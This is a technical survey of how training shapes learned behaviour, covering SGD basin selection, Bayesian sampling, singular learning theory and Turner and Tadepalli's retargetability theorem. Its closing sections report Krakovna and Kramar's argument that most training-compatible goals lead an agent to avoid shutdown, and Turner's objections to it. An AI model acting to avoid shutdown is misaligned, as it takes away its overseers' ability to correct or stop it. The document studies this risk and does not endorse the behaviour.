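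*What is the long-run distribution of stochastic gradient descent?* (Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues, 2024) compares separate basins and shows that the time SGD spends in each resembles the Boltzmann–Gibbs distribution from physics, with the learning rate η as the temperature. Each basin has an energy that depends on the loss and the noise, and the basin with the lowest energy need not contain the lowest loss. If two basins differ in energy by 0.1, the odds of finding SGD in the lower-energy one are roughly e^(0.1/η), or about 22,000 to 1 at η = 0.01. But those odds apply only after SGD has had time to move between the basins many times. If half the runs start in each basin and none crosses before training stops, half will still be in each basin at the end.

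To describe the split in a finite run, a diffusion has to cover training from the start. *A Diffusion Analysis of Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits* (Lattimore, 2026) does this for bandits, one of the simplest reinforcement learning problems. The agent keeps a score for each arm and pulls arms with higher scores more often. After each pull, it adjusts the scores according to the reward. In the case of interest, the second-best arm's average reward is only Δ below the best arm's, and all the other arms are much worse. All the scores start equal.

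The poor arms quickly lose probability while the scores of the two good arms rise. But whichever good arm gets ahead is pulled more often, so its score also rises faster. Let Z be the best arm's score minus that of the runner-up. While Z is small and the poor arms are still in play, Lattimore approximates it by

dZ = (Δ + Z/2) ds + √η dB

where s is a rescaled measure of time. The term Z/2 is the feedback, since any lead makes itself larger. Z then has a normal distribution with mean 2(e^(s/2) − 1)Δ and variance η(e^s − 1). As s grows, the mean and the standard deviation increase at the same rate, so the probability that the wrong arm is ahead settles near Φ(−2Δ/√η), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Δ = 0.002, this is about 48% at a learning rate of 0.01, 34% at 0.0001 and 2% at 0.000004.

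Lattimore uses the approximation to guide a proof, so the percentages are only indicative. The theorem requires enough poor arms, noise only in the rewards of the two good arms, and a learning rate that is not too small compared with Δ². Under these conditions, training favours the wrong arm for the whole run with some fixed positive probability. Simulations of the ordinary step-by-step algorithm show the same behaviour. Lattimore believes the diffusion approximates this algorithm well, but has not proved it. He thinks only the two-armed version of the problem is properly understood, which suggests that deep reinforcement learning is far from a similar analysis.

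### Training as approximate Bayesian sampling

Another approach ignores the path of training and asks how much of the space of weights leads to each possible behaviour. Let P(f) be the probability that a network with randomly drawn weights computes the function f. Given training data S, discard every function that gets a training example wrong and rescale the rest:

P_B(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total probability of all the functions that fit. This is a Bayesian posterior, a distribution over hypotheses updated on data. The conjecture is that SGD finds functions with roughly these probabilities, which would make the shape of the network more important than the details of training.

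Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues tested this in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020) by training a million networks to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Each network trained on 10,000 images until it classified them all correctly, and then classified 100 test images. The researchers defined a function as a list of labels for those 100 images, so there were about 10³⁰ possible functions. They also drew a million samples from the posterior using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that matches random networks exactly in the limit of infinite width.

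The trained networks and the posterior samples had 913 functions in common. These accounted for 97.70% of the trained networks and 99.96% of the posterior samples, and a few tens of them made up 90% of the probability in each. This is close agreement given how many functions were possible. Similar comparisons with other networks, optimisers and datasets showed strong correlations. For the high-probability functions, the two estimates typically agreed to within a factor of ten. That supports the claim that SGD and the posterior favour the same functions, but it isn't precise enough for an analyst who needs to know whether a failure has a probability of 3% or 30%.

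Later work suggests that the agreement depends on the network and the amount of data. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) compared trained networks with randomly sampled ones that fit the same small datasets. Making the networks wider improved the trained ones on new examples but had little effect on the random ones, so training must have contributed to the improvement. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves, for a simplified model called matrix factorisation, that most solutions fitting the data generalise well when the network is deep relative to its width, but not when it is wide relative to its depth. In experiments with three architectures and two datasets, *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) found that SGD's advantage over random sampling generally shrank as the training set grew.

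There are also theoretical reasons to expect SGD to differ from posterior sampling. According to *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2017), SGD would sample from a posterior if it ran for long enough and its noise were equally strong in every direction and at every point. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) relies on the weaker assumption that the noise changes slowly as the weights change. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) calls the strict version of the hypothesis "likely false" for real networks, partly because sampling the posterior would take unrealistically long. Hennick and De Baerdemacker take an intermediate position in *Almost Bayesian* (2025), arguing that late in training SGD settles locally into a modified posterior that accounts for which regions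 it can reach.

In reinforcement learning, the noise assumption is harder to defend. In Lattimore's bandit, for example, the noise in the scores dies away as the policy commits to one arm. A bigger problem is that the posterior needs a dataset S, and every reinforcement learning run collects its own. The probability that training produces a function f is

Pr(f) = Σ Pr(S) · Pr(f | S)

with the sum running over all the datasets that a run might collect. Even if the Bayesian hypothesis gave Pr(f | S) exactly, Pr(S) would still depend on the whole sequence of policies during training. In the two-armed bandit, the pulls and rewards determine the final policy completely. All the uncertainty about which arm it favours is therefore in S, where the hypothesis does not apply.

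### Singular learning theory for policies

The closest attempt to extend the Bayesian picture to reinforcement learning comes from singular learning theory, which studies posteriors for models such as neural networks, where many different weights can produce the same behaviour. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, replace prediction error with regret, the gap between a policy's expected return and the best achievable one. Their posterior after n trajectories is

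p(w | data) ∝ φ(w) exp(−nGₙ(w))

where φ is the distribution over weights before any data and Gₙ(w) is the estimated regret at w. Earlier policies collected the trajectories, so the estimate weights each one by how much more or less probable it would be under w. The environment's probabilities cancel out of this ratio, which leaves only the action probabilities of the two policies.

How much posterior probability a region receives depends on its regret and on its local learning coefficient, λ, which measures how quickly the volume of nearly optimal weights shrinks as the standard for "nearly optimal" gets stricter. If the regret near a minimum grows like w², then λ = 1/2, and halving the tolerance leaves 71% of the volume. If it grows like w⁴, the minimum is flatter, λ = 1/4, and 84% remains. A region with a lower λ has more room for good weights, and in this theory it counts as simpler.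 For large n, the negative logarithm of a region's unnormalised posterior probability is approximately

nGₙ + λ log n

so smaller values are better. Regret is multiplied by n and complexity only by log n. A simple policy with higher regret can therefore dominate at first, before a more complex and better one takes over at the sample size n* that satisfies

n* / log n* = (difference in λ) / (difference in regret)

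To see whether real training proceeds in similar stages, Elliott and colleagues trained networks to move a mouse to a piece of cheese in an 11-by-11 grid. In the main runs, the cheese had a 60% chance of appearing in a random cell and otherwise sat in the top-left corner. They used REINFORCE, a basic training method that makes actions more probable according to the rewards that follow them. The mouse first moved up or left at random, then headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if it lay on the way, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each transition, regret dropped sharply and the estimated λ rose. Over 25 runs, the estimates averaged 28, 126 and 329 in the three stages.

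This is good evidence that the theory captures something about the order in which policies appear, at least in this small environment. The researchers chose the settings for these 25 runs to make the two transitions as common as possible, so the results do not show how often other pipelines would go through such stages. The theorem also requires that no possible trajectory does better than the optimal expected return from its starting state. Deterministic environments meet this condition if the network can represent an optimal policy, but many stochastic environments do not. The theorem also takes the sequence of data-collecting policies as given. In training, each of those policies results from earlier trajectories, so the distribution of datasets is still missing.

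The posterior also can't simply stand in for the policy distribution, because it would switch between stages too abruptly. The first two stages differ by about 98 in λ. If we take 0.1 as an illustrative difference in regret, the posterior would switch from one to the other at about 8,900 trajectories. Ignoring the smaller terms in the formula, the odds would go from 100 to 1 in favour of the simpler policy to 100 to 1 against it within about 100 trajectories. Outside that narrow window, almost every policy drawn from the posterior would be in the same stage.

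Real runs were less uniform. With a 70% chance of a random cheese location and a discount factor of 0.98, some runs went through the middle stage and others skipped it, although they differed only in their seed. Elliott and colleagues say that nobody has yet worked out the precise relation between their posterior and the distribution of policies that SGD training produces.

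## Testing whether outcomes can be swapped by changing the reward

A claim about most settings depends only on which of two sets of outcomes is more probable at each setting, so the analyst doesn't need to know or approximate the policy distribution. Suppose that whenever a pipeline makes outcome A more probable than outcome B, swapping two entries of the reward function makes B more probable than A. Then each setting that favours A has its own partner that favours B, so the settings that favour A cannot be the majority.

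Whether swapping the rewards reverses which outcome is more likely depends on the pipeline. In the two-armed bandit with ε = 0.1, swapping the payoffs of 0.5 and 1 changes which arm the agent is more likely to end on after 20 trials. After 10 trials it does not, because the agent ends on arm 1 with probability 0.60 even when arm 2 pays more. That probability falls below one half at the 14th trial, when it drops from 0.51 to 0.49.

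Turner and Tadepalli call the property that the bandit gains at that point retargetability. Their theorem turns it into a count of settings.

### Counting the variants of a reward function

The first example is Pac-Man, a video game character chased through a maze by ghosts. Suppose he is next to a ghost and can either be caught at once or escape and finish the game at an apple or a cherry. Let A contain the ghost ending and B the two fruit endings. The setting θ assigns a reward to each ending, and the agent picks the one with the highest reward. If the ghost, apple and cherry are worth 10, 5 and 0, he walks into the ghost.

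The orbit of a setting consists of all the variants that result from rearranging its entries. Three different numbers have six arrangements:

| Setting | Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Ending chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u | 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| u, ghost and apple swapped | 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| u, ghost and cherry swapped | 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |
| u′ | 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| u′, ghost and apple swapped | 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
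| u′, ghost and cherry swapped | 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |

Two arrangements lead to the ghost and four lead to fruit. Each arrangement that leads to the ghost has two variants of its own that lead to fruit, one for each swap.

Orbits can be smaller if some entries are equal. The reward vector (10, 0, 0) has only three arrangements, and (5, 5, 5) has one. Every reward function belongs to exactly one orbit, so a statement that holds in every orbit covers all reward functions, and the analyst doesn't have to assume a probability distribution over them.

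### The criterion and its proof

Say that a setting favours A if p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), and favours B if the inequality goes the other way. A pipeline is simply retargetable from A to B if there is one permutation φ such that

p(A | θ) > p(B | θ) implies p(A | φ·θ) < p(B | φ·θ)

for every setting θ, where φ·θ is the setting after the rearrangement. This definition assumes that every rearrangement of an allowed setting is also allowed.

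The n-fold version uses n permutations, φ₁ to φₙ, which the analyst may choose separately for each orbit. They must meet three conditions:

1. Each permutation turns every setting in the orbit that favours A into one that favours B.
2. The resulting settings all belong to the set of settings under analysis.
3. Two different permutations never produce the same setting, even when applied to different settings that favour A.

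If the conditions hold, every orbit contains at least n times as many settings that favour B as settings that favour A.

The proof is a count. Take one orbit, and let a be the number of its settings that favour A and b the number that favour B. Apply φ₁ to all the settings that favour A. This gives a list of a settings, all different, because a permutation can be undone and so cannot send two settings to the same place. By the first two conditions, everything on the list is an allowed setting that favours B. The permutations φ₂ to φₙ give further lists of the same length, and by the last condition no setting appears on two lists. The orbit therefore contains at least n × a settings that favour B:

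b ≥ n·a

In the Pac-Man example, n is 2 (the two swaps), a is 2 and b is 4.

The count can fail if the lists overlap. Turner and Tadepalli construct a case where the entries for the ghost, apple and cherry are 1, 2 and 3 in some order. The decision rule favours the ghost at (1, 3, 2), (2, 1, 3) and (3, 2, 1), and fruit at the other three settings. Swapping the ghost's entry with either the apple's or the cherry's turns every ghost setting into a fruit setting, but both swaps produce the same three fruit settings. The ratio of fruit settings to ghost settings is therefore 3 to 3 instead of 2 to 1.

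Settings where A and B are equally probable count toward neither. If these ties are included, B is at least as probable as A in at least n/(n + 1) of the settings in each orbit, which is two thirds for Pac-Man.

The setting can be something other than a reward function. Suppose it is a number from 1 to 6, and the agent walks into the ghost only if the number is 1. Swapping 1 with each of the other five numbers meets the conditions for n = 5, and the orbit contains five settings that favour fruit and one that favours the ghost.

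### What the count ignores

The theorem uses only the sign of p(B | θ) − p(A | θ), so a setting where B has probability 0.51 counts as much as one where it has probability 0.99. As a result, the theorem can apply to pipelines whose probabilities nobody can calculate, but it gives little information about any single setting.

Suppose the agent no longer always picks the best ending, but chooses each ending with probability proportional to e^(reward/temperature). At temperature 1, it picks the ghost with probability 0.993 when the ghost is worth 10 and 0.007 when the ghost is worth 5, and the orbit still splits 4 to 2. At temperature 100, the agent is nearly indifferent and picks the ghost with probability 0.35 even when the ghost is worth 10, so all six settings favour fruit. Both agents satisfy the theorem with n = 2, although they behave very differently.

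Turner and Tadepalli prove the same result for agents that minimise reward, agents that sample a few options and take the best, and agents that choose at random among all options worth at least some threshold. With a threshold of 3, this last kind of agent favours fruit over the ghost at two of the six settings and is evenly split at the other four. Their general theorem covers every decision rule that depends only on the expected rewards of the available options, so an agent can be bad at maximising reward and still be retargetable, though not if it walks into the ghost whatever the rewards are.

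The general theorem requires a certain symmetry between the options, and having more options in B is not always enough. Suppose A is a guaranteed outcome X, and B contains two gambles between outcomes Y and Z, one with odds of 30 to 70 and the other with odds of 70 to 30. The rewards are 10, 9 and 0 in some order. If X is worth 10 or 9, it beats both gambles, whose expected reward is at most 7. A gamble wins only if X is worth 0. The single option in A is therefore best in four of the six possible reward assignments. No rearrangement of X, Y and Z turns a guaranteed outcome into a gamble, so B doesn't contain a copy of A in the sense the theorem requires.

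Discarding the sizes of the probabilities also means that majorities cannot always be chained together. Here are three settings from one orbit and the probabilities they give to three outcomes:

| Outcome | Setting 1 | Setting 2 | Setting 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 |
| Y | 3/6 | 1/6 | 2/6 |
| Z | 2/6 | 3/6 | 1/6 |

X is more probable than Y at two of the three settings, Y is more probable than Z at two, and Z is more probable than X at two. The first two majorities therefore don't imply that X is usually more probable than Z, so an analyst has to check that pair separately.

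The theorem's count is also over settings, and *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the theorem as a statement about orbits of objectives, not about any fixed agent. Training shapes an agent's goals, as *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (2023) points out, so those goals are not random draws from an orbit.

### A bandit with a learned policy

So far the agent has known every option's reward. In the five-armed bandit mentioned earlier, it has to learn the rewards, which makes this the simplest case in which the theorem applies to a trained policy. Let A be arm 1 and B the other four arms.

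As in the two-armed bandit, the agent needs to pull the best arm only once to learn that it is best. In the worst case, the best arm is never the current favourite, so the agent pulls it only by exploring, with probability ε/4 per trial. The probability of missing it in all T trials is then (1 − ε/4)^T, so the probability of learning the best arm is at least 1 − (1 − ε/4)^T, which is 0.92 for 100 trials at ε = 0.1.

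The four permutations swap the payoff of arm 1 with that of arm 2, 3, 4 or 5. If a setting favours arm 1, then arm 1 has the highest payoff, since otherwise the agent would probably have learned a better arm. After the swap with arm 3, for example, arm 3 has the highest payoff and the agent learns it with probability at least 0.92, so the new setting favours B. The new setting is allowed because all payoffs are. Each swap makes a different arm the best one, so no two swaps can produce the same setting. The bandit is therefore 4-fold retargetable from A to B.

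With payoffs of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, the orbit has 120 settings. Arm 1 is best in 24 of them and another arm is best in the remaining 96, four times as many.

The proof requires the agent to learn the best arm with probability above one half, and 0.92 is well above that. At ε = 0.1, the bound passes one half after 28 trials. The theorem gives the same 4-to-1 ratio for 28 trials as for 10,000, although the agent is much more reliable after 10,000.

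If all five arms give the same reward, Turner and Tadepalli argue by symmetry that the agent ends on each with probability 1/5, which favours B by 4/5 to 1/5. This holds if neither the initial estimates nor the tie-breaking rule gives arm 1 an advantage. In the two-armed bandit from earlier, where ties go to arm 1, the agent always ends on arm 1 when the rewards are equal, and swapping them doesn't change that.

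### Montezuma's Revenge

In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the player has to find a way through a temple full of traps, starting in a room with a key, a ladder and a locked door. Turner and Tadepalli ask whether agents tend to leave this first room within 1,000 steps.

An analyst first has to decide which outcomes the permutations rearrange. Suppose that climbing down the ladder is the only opening move that keeps the agent alive. If the reward depends only on the opening move, an agent that maximises it will choose one of the other four moves under most reward settings, and die. If the reward depends on where the agent ends up, most settings favour climbing down, because nearly all the possible endings require the agent to survive. For the first room, the relevant outcomes are the final ones.

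Suppose an agent can reach any possible screen at step 1,000 and always picks the one with the highest reward, breaking ties at random. Leaving the room makes many more screens possible, since the score, inventory and surroundings can all vary. If the ratio of screens that require leaving to screens that don't is n, rounded down, then at least n times as many reward settings favour the first group as favour the second. With invented counts of 50,500 screens that require leaving and 1,000 that don't, at least 50 times as many settings would favour the first group.

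If the agent ends on a screen that it can reach only by leaving the room, it must have left, but if it ends on any other screen, it may have stayed or may have left and come back. The probability of leaving is therefore at least the probability of ending on a screen that requires leaving, and the probability of staying is at most the probability of ending on one that doesn't. Both inequalities favour leaving, so the majority that holds for the screens also holds for leaving the room.

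Choosing a random final screen is also very different from pressing random buttons, because an agent that presses random buttons may never reach the door. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a random destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random.

#### Rewards for items

A reward function that assigns an arbitrary number to every screen would look like noise to a human designer. A more realistic one gives a fixed reward for each key, sword, torch and amulet in the agent's inventory at the end, so the setting is a list of four numbers. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with the key or with nothing. It has to leave to finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's reward with that of each other item gives three permutations. Turner and Tadepalli prove that an exact maximiser is more likely to leave than to stay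 at a ratio of at least 3 to 1.

For example, the rewards 5, −1, −2 and −3 have 24 arrangements. Only the 6 that give the key the positive reward can favour staying. In the other 18, the agent does best with a different item and has to leave to get it. If all four rewards are positive, the agent can always earn more by leaving and finishing with several items.

#### Agents that have to learn

The argument is informal for a learning algorithm. Suppose the algorithm can explore three more rooms, which is enough to find the sword, and that the item rewards are positive and all different. If its policies stay in the first room, Turner and Tadepalli infer that the key must be worth more than the sword, since otherwise the agent would have gone for the sword. Swapping the two rewards makes the sword worth more, so the agent leaves. This is simple retargetability, with the swap as the one permutation.

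The inference assumes that training produces a policy that fetches the sword whenever the sword is worth more than the key. That is reasonable for a good algorithm, but it isn't derived from how the network learns. An agent that can collect both items gains nothing by staying, so an algorithm whose policies stay has already failed to maximise reward. It is therefore less certain what such an algorithm would do after the swap.

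DQN fails the criterion. In published experiments, the basic version scored zero on the game, which means it never picked up the key. Turner and Tadepalli point out that such an agent would receive zero reward whatever the items were worth. Its training and policy distribution would therefore be the same under every setting of the item rewards. If the distribution favours staying under one setting, it favours staying under all of them, and rearranging the item rewards can't change this.

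Go-Explore is a more promising candidate. This algorithm returns to places it has already reached and explores onward from them. In *Go-Explore* (2019), it averaged 43,763 points on *Montezuma's Revenge* without game-specific knowledge and 666,474 with it, compared with about 11,500 for the best earlier exploration methods. In *First return, then explore* (2020), it also beat the human world record of 1.2 million. Because it explores so widely, it can discover what happens when it brings back different items. But these scores come from training on the game's own reward, so they are only indirect evidence that rearranging the item rewards would change where the agent ends up.

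Turner and Tadepalli's proofs cover exact maximisers, the other decision rules described above and the bandit. Their conclusions about deep reinforcement learning in *Montezuma's Revenge* rest on the informal argument. They also speculate that more impressive algorithms will generally be more retargetable.

### Testing retargetability with training runs

Where no proof is available, an analyst could test the criterion by experiment. The procedure below is a proposal, not an established method.

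The experimenter defines two non-overlapping sets of final outcomes, A and B, with a rule for assigning each episode to one of them, then chooses a reward function and lists its orbit. For every setting in the orbit, the experimenter trains an odd number of policies with new seeds, runs each policy for one episode, and records whether it ended in A or B. The set that more episodes ended in is the estimate of which set that setting favours.

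Running one episode per policy matches the definition of p(X | θ), which combines chance in training with chance within episodes. Suppose 60% of the policies do A in 55% of their episodes and the other 40% always do B. Most policies favour A, but a random episode of a random policy ends in A with probability 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.33. An analyst who wants the share of policies that usually do A can instead run more episodes per policy and count those policies. The theorem still applies, because it holds for any numerical scores given to A and B at each setting.

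The number of runs needed depends on how unequal the outcome probabilities are. If the less probable outcome has probability 0.2, it will win the majority of 11 runs 1.2% of the time. Four items with different rewards have 24 arrangements, so the probability of at least one wrong majority could be as high as 24 × 0.012, or about 0.28, by the union bound, which adds up the individual error probabilities. With 21 runs per arrangement, the individual error probability falls to about 0.1% and the bound to about 0.02, but the total number of training runs rises from 264 to 504.

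The more probable outcome is harder to identify when the two probabilities are close. If the less probable outcome has probability 0.4, it occurs in the majority of 21 runs about 17% of the time. One remedy is to leave a setting undecided unless at least 15 of the 21 runs agree. The probability of choosing the less probable outcome is then below 4%, no matter how close the two probabilities are. But a setting with a true split of 80 to 20 remains undecided about 11% of the time.

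An orbit takes fewer runs to test when its reward vectors have repeated entries. If the reward function gives 1 for one item and 0 for the rest, there are four settings, and 21 runs at each make 84 in total. A retargetable pipeline might produce policies that stay in the first room when the key carries the reward and leave when any of the other three items does. With DQN, staying should be more likely than leaving in all four settings.

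Once the analyst has tested the whole orbit in this way, they can count the majorities directly, and the theorem adds nothing for that orbit. The theorem is more useful when the orbit is too large to test. For example, ten items with different rewards have more than 3.6 million arrangements. The analyst could train on a random sample of these to estimate the share that favours B, or could find settings that favour A, apply a proposed swap to each, and train again. If a swapped setting still favours A, the swap doesn't meet the criterion. Repeated successes suggest that the swap meets the criterion but don't prove it, because the first condition applies to every setting in the orbit that favours A.

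Swapping numbers in the configuration file might not swap the rewards that the agent receives, so it helps to log the rewards that reach the learning algorithm. Atari pipelines often clip rewards to the range from −1 to 1, so a key worth 5 and a sword worth 2 both give a reward of 1. The environment can also distort rewards. On *Montezuma's Revenge*, the standard Atari software wrongly gave a reward of −1 million when the score exceeded 1 million. *First return, then explore* had to fix this bug before training for higher scores.

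### Where the criterion fails

If a reward is constant, all its entries are equal and rearranging them changes nothing. A pipeline that favours A at such a setting therefore can't be retargetable over any collection of settings that includes it. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, a policy trained without reward will tend to stay in the first room, which is why Turner and Tadepalli exclude constant item rewards from their argument about learning algorithms. Rewards of 1.00 and 1.01 are formally different, but the difference may have no effect in a short training run.

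Weak exploration can prevent a swap, because an agent can respond only to rewards it finds. If the reward is 1 for being at the starting position and 0 everywhere else, almost any algorithm will learn to stay put. If the rewards for the starting position and the end of the game are swapped, the algorithm would have to find a single reward after a very long sequence of correct moves, and most algorithms would fail.

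When some outcomes are much easier to find than others, most reward settings may favour the smaller set of outcomes. Suppose Pac-Man chooses among 1,000 levers, of which 600 lead to the ghost, 398 to the apple and 2 to the cherry. One ending gives a reward of 1 and the others give 0. The agent tries 20 levers at random, then picks the lever with the highest estimated reward. Untried levers have an estimate of 0, and the agent breaks ties at random. If the reward is at the ghost or the apple, the agent almost certainly finds it. If the reward is at the cherry, the agent misses it with probability 0.96 and then picks a lever at random, so it ends at the ghost with an overall probability of about 0.58. Two of the three reward settings therefore favour the ghost over the apple and cherry combined, even though the ghost is only one of the three endings.

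**Strong inductive bias.** A pipeline may favour some behaviour regardless of the reward, perhaps because the network started from demonstrations of that behaviour or because the reward includes a fixed bonus for it. A mild bias need not matter. If arm 1 of the five-armed bandit with payoffs of 1 to 5 gets a bonus of 0.5, a maximiser still chooses it only when its payoff is 5, so the other arms are still favoured in 96 of the 120 settings. With a bonus of 2.5, the maximiser chooses arm 1 whenever its payoff is 3, 4 or 5, which happens in 72 of the 120 settings.

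Designers consider only some reward functions, and this set may not be closed under permutation, so the swap used in the argument may produce a reward function they would never use. If they always give the key the only positive reward, just 6 of the 24 arrangements of 5, −1, −2 and −3 remain, and the 18 that guaranteed a majority for leaving are excluded.

This problem is common with rewards that vary smoothly. If a robot's reward is the distance it has moved to the right, swapping the rewards of two positions creates a jagged function that nobody would write. A family of smooth rewards may still allow other permutations. Reversing left and right turns a reward for moving right into a reward for moving left, and both are plausible settings. If the robot's body and surroundings are symmetric, training should produce mirror-image behaviour. This one permutation gives a ratio of at least 1 to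 1.

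## Moving from most reward functions to a trained agent

Even if most reward settings favour outcome set B, a trained agent may not reach an outcome in B. Its behaviour also depends on how likely the designers are to use each setting and how probable B is under that setting.

### Unequal weights

Take an orbit in which *a* settings favour A and *b* settings favour B, with b ≥ n·a, as the retargetability theorem guarantees. Suppose that designers pick settings at random, but not uniformly, and that no setting in the orbit is more than r times as likely as another. If the least likely setting has probability w, the settings that favour B have a total probability of at least b·w, and those that favour A have at most a·r·w. Therefore

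odds of a B-favouring over an A-favouring setting ≥ (b·w) / (a·r·w) ≥ n/r

Leaving ties aside, the probability of drawing a setting that favours B is at least n/(n + r).

In the Pac-Man example, four arrangements of the rewards favour fruit and two favour the ghost, so n is 2. If designers are three times as likely to use each ghost arrangement as each fruit arrangement, the weights are 6 for the ghost and 4 for fruit. The probability of a setting that favours fruit is then 40%, which equals the bound. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where n is 3 for the four item rewards, if a designer is ten times as likely to reward the key, the probability of a setting that favours leaving the room could fall to 23%.

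The ratio r only compares settings within an orbit. If the bound holds in every orbit, it also holds overall, however likely each orbit is. The bound is worst-case because r depends on the most and least likely settings. The exact odds are b/a times the ratio of the average probability of a B-favouring setting to that of an A-favouring one. A few very unlikely settings therefore make little difference to these odds if the averages are close.

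### Narrow margins

Suppose an orbit has four equally likely settings. Three of them give B a probability of 0.51 and A a probability of 0.49, and the fourth always produces A. B is more likely than A in three of the four settings, but its overall probability is only 3 × 0.51 / 4, or about 38%.

The two-armed bandit is a less artificial case. After 20 trials at ε = 0.1, the agent ends on arm 1 with probability 0.98 when that arm pays more and 0.36 when it pays less, so it usually ends on the better arm under either order of the payoffs. If both orders are equally likely, it ends on arm 1 with probability 0.67.

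If every B-favouring setting gives B a probability of at least q, and there are no ties, the overall probability of B is at least q·n/(n + r). With equal weights, this bound exceeds one half only if q is above 2/3 for n = 3 and above 0.51 for n = 50.

A stronger form of retargetability requires that whenever a setting favours A by some margin, the swapped setting favours B by at least as much. If all settings in the orbit are equally likely, B is then at least as probable as A on average over the orbit. The bandit doesn't meet the margin condition, because swapping the payoffs turns a margin of 0.96 for arm 1 into a margin of only 0.28 for arm 2. Anyone who has trained policies at both settings can estimate the two margins from those runs.

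### Goals that fit the training data

The training reward may not determine what the agent does in situations that training never covered. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar of DeepMind keep the training reward fixed and apply the theorem to the goals an agent could have learned from it. They represent each goal as a reward function, which may differ from the training reward.

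The training-compatible goal set contains every reward function under which the agent takes an optimal action in each state it visited during training.

In the video game CoinRun, the agent receives a reward for reaching a coin, which during training is always at the end of the level. A reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end both fit everything the agent does in training. When experimenters put the coin elsewhere, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when an agent competently pursues an unintended goal in a new situation, even though the feedback during training was correct.

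Krakovna and Kramar then consider an agent in a state it has never visited. One action shuts the agent down, which leads with certainty to a final state it has also never visited. The other actions let it continue. Some of the states it can reach are recurrent, meaning the agent can follow a policy that always brings it back to them. It can collect the reward of a recurrent state repeatedly, but that of the shutdown state only once.

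Let V be the expected number of visits to a recurrent state, with later visits discounted. For a state that the agent reaches after k steps and then revisits every k steps,

V = γ^(k−1) / (1 − γ^k)

With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and k = 10, V is about 9.5. If the rewards are 10 for shutdown and 0.5 for the recurrent state, shutting down is worth 10 and the repeated visits about 4.8, so the agent prefers shutdown to the loop. If the two rewards are swapped, shutdown is worth 0.5 and the visits about 95. (These values omit the first-step discount, which is the same for both options.) More generally, if shutdown is optimal for some goal and V is greater than 1, swapping these two rewards produces a goal for which shutdown is not optimal.

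Each recurrent state with V above 1 provides a separate swap. If there are n of them, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals in the set lead the agent to avoid shutdown. Raising the discount factor can bring in more states, as this table shows for three of them:

| Discount factor | V for k = 1 | V for k = 10 | V for k = 100 | Guaranteed share from these three states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.6 | 0.00003 | 1/2 |
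| 0.99 | 100 | 9.5 | 0.6 | 2/3 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99.6 | 9.5 | 3/4 |

The result depends on several assumptions besides a high discount factor and finite numbers of states and actions. The agent must learn a goal from the set and act optimally for it. This removes the margin problem, because an optimal agent with a given goal either shuts down or doesn't, except when the options are tied.

The goal must also be drawn uniformly at random from the set, which solves the weighting problem by making r equal to 1. The argument still works if the draw is somewhat uneven. With nine suitable recurrent states and r = 3, the odds are still at least 3 to 1 that the agent avoids shutdown. With r = 9, the guarantee falls to even odds.

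Rewards must be nonnegative, because an agent that loses reward with every additional step has a reason to stop as soon as it can. For example, if shutdown has a reward of −1, the recurrent state has a reward of −2, and V is 9.5, then shutting down is worth −1 and the repeated visits are worth −19. Swapping the two rewards changes these values to −2 and −9.5, so shutdown is still better than the loop.

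Finally, the agent must not be able to reach any training state from the new state. Training constrains the rewards of the states that the agent visited, so swapping one of those rewards could produce a goal that no longer fits the agent's behaviour. Swapping the rewards of two unvisited states leaves the rewards in the training data unchanged, so Krakovna and Kramar conclude that the new goal is still in the set.

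That conclusion may not hold if the agent could have entered the new region during training but never did. Moving a large reward from the shutdown state to a recurrent state might make the region so valuable that going there would have been the best action in a state the agent visited during training. The agent's actual behaviour would then not be optimal for the new goal. The swap avoids this problem if the agent could not reach the region during training, or if compatibility depends only on rewards in the states it visited.

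### Whether training produces a goal

Turner, whose theorem the argument uses, objects to the premise that the agent learns a goal and acts optimally for it. In algorithms such as PPO, the reward guides weight updates, but the network doesn't have to represent the reward or try to obtain it. Krakovna and Kramar don't assume that the agent pursues the training reward, but Turner objects that they have no good reason to assume the agent maximises some other reward function that fits the same data. He has said that he regrets the thousands of hours he spent on his power-seeking theorems.

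Turner's main evidence is an experiment in which a network learned to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the 5-by-5 area at the top right. In later tests with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse tended to go to the top right, but sometimes went to the cheese. This behaviour would be very unlikely if the goal were drawn uniformly from the training-compatible goals, because few of them would send the mouse to the top right. They can assign any rewards to unfamiliar mazes, for example 1 for the bottom-left square and 0 for the rest. Turner had predicted the tendency to go to the top right from what training had rewarded.

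Krakovna accepted that the goal set doesn't generally predict how a network will behave in new situations, but claimed that avoiding shutdown can still be predictable because so many different goals favour it. Another defender of the argument pointed out that a policy can be optimal for a reward function without explicitly representing it. Similarly, a reader of Turner's 2024 essay *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* agreed that some reinforcement learning algorithms don't maximise reward directly, but thought that they maximise it in a looser sense.

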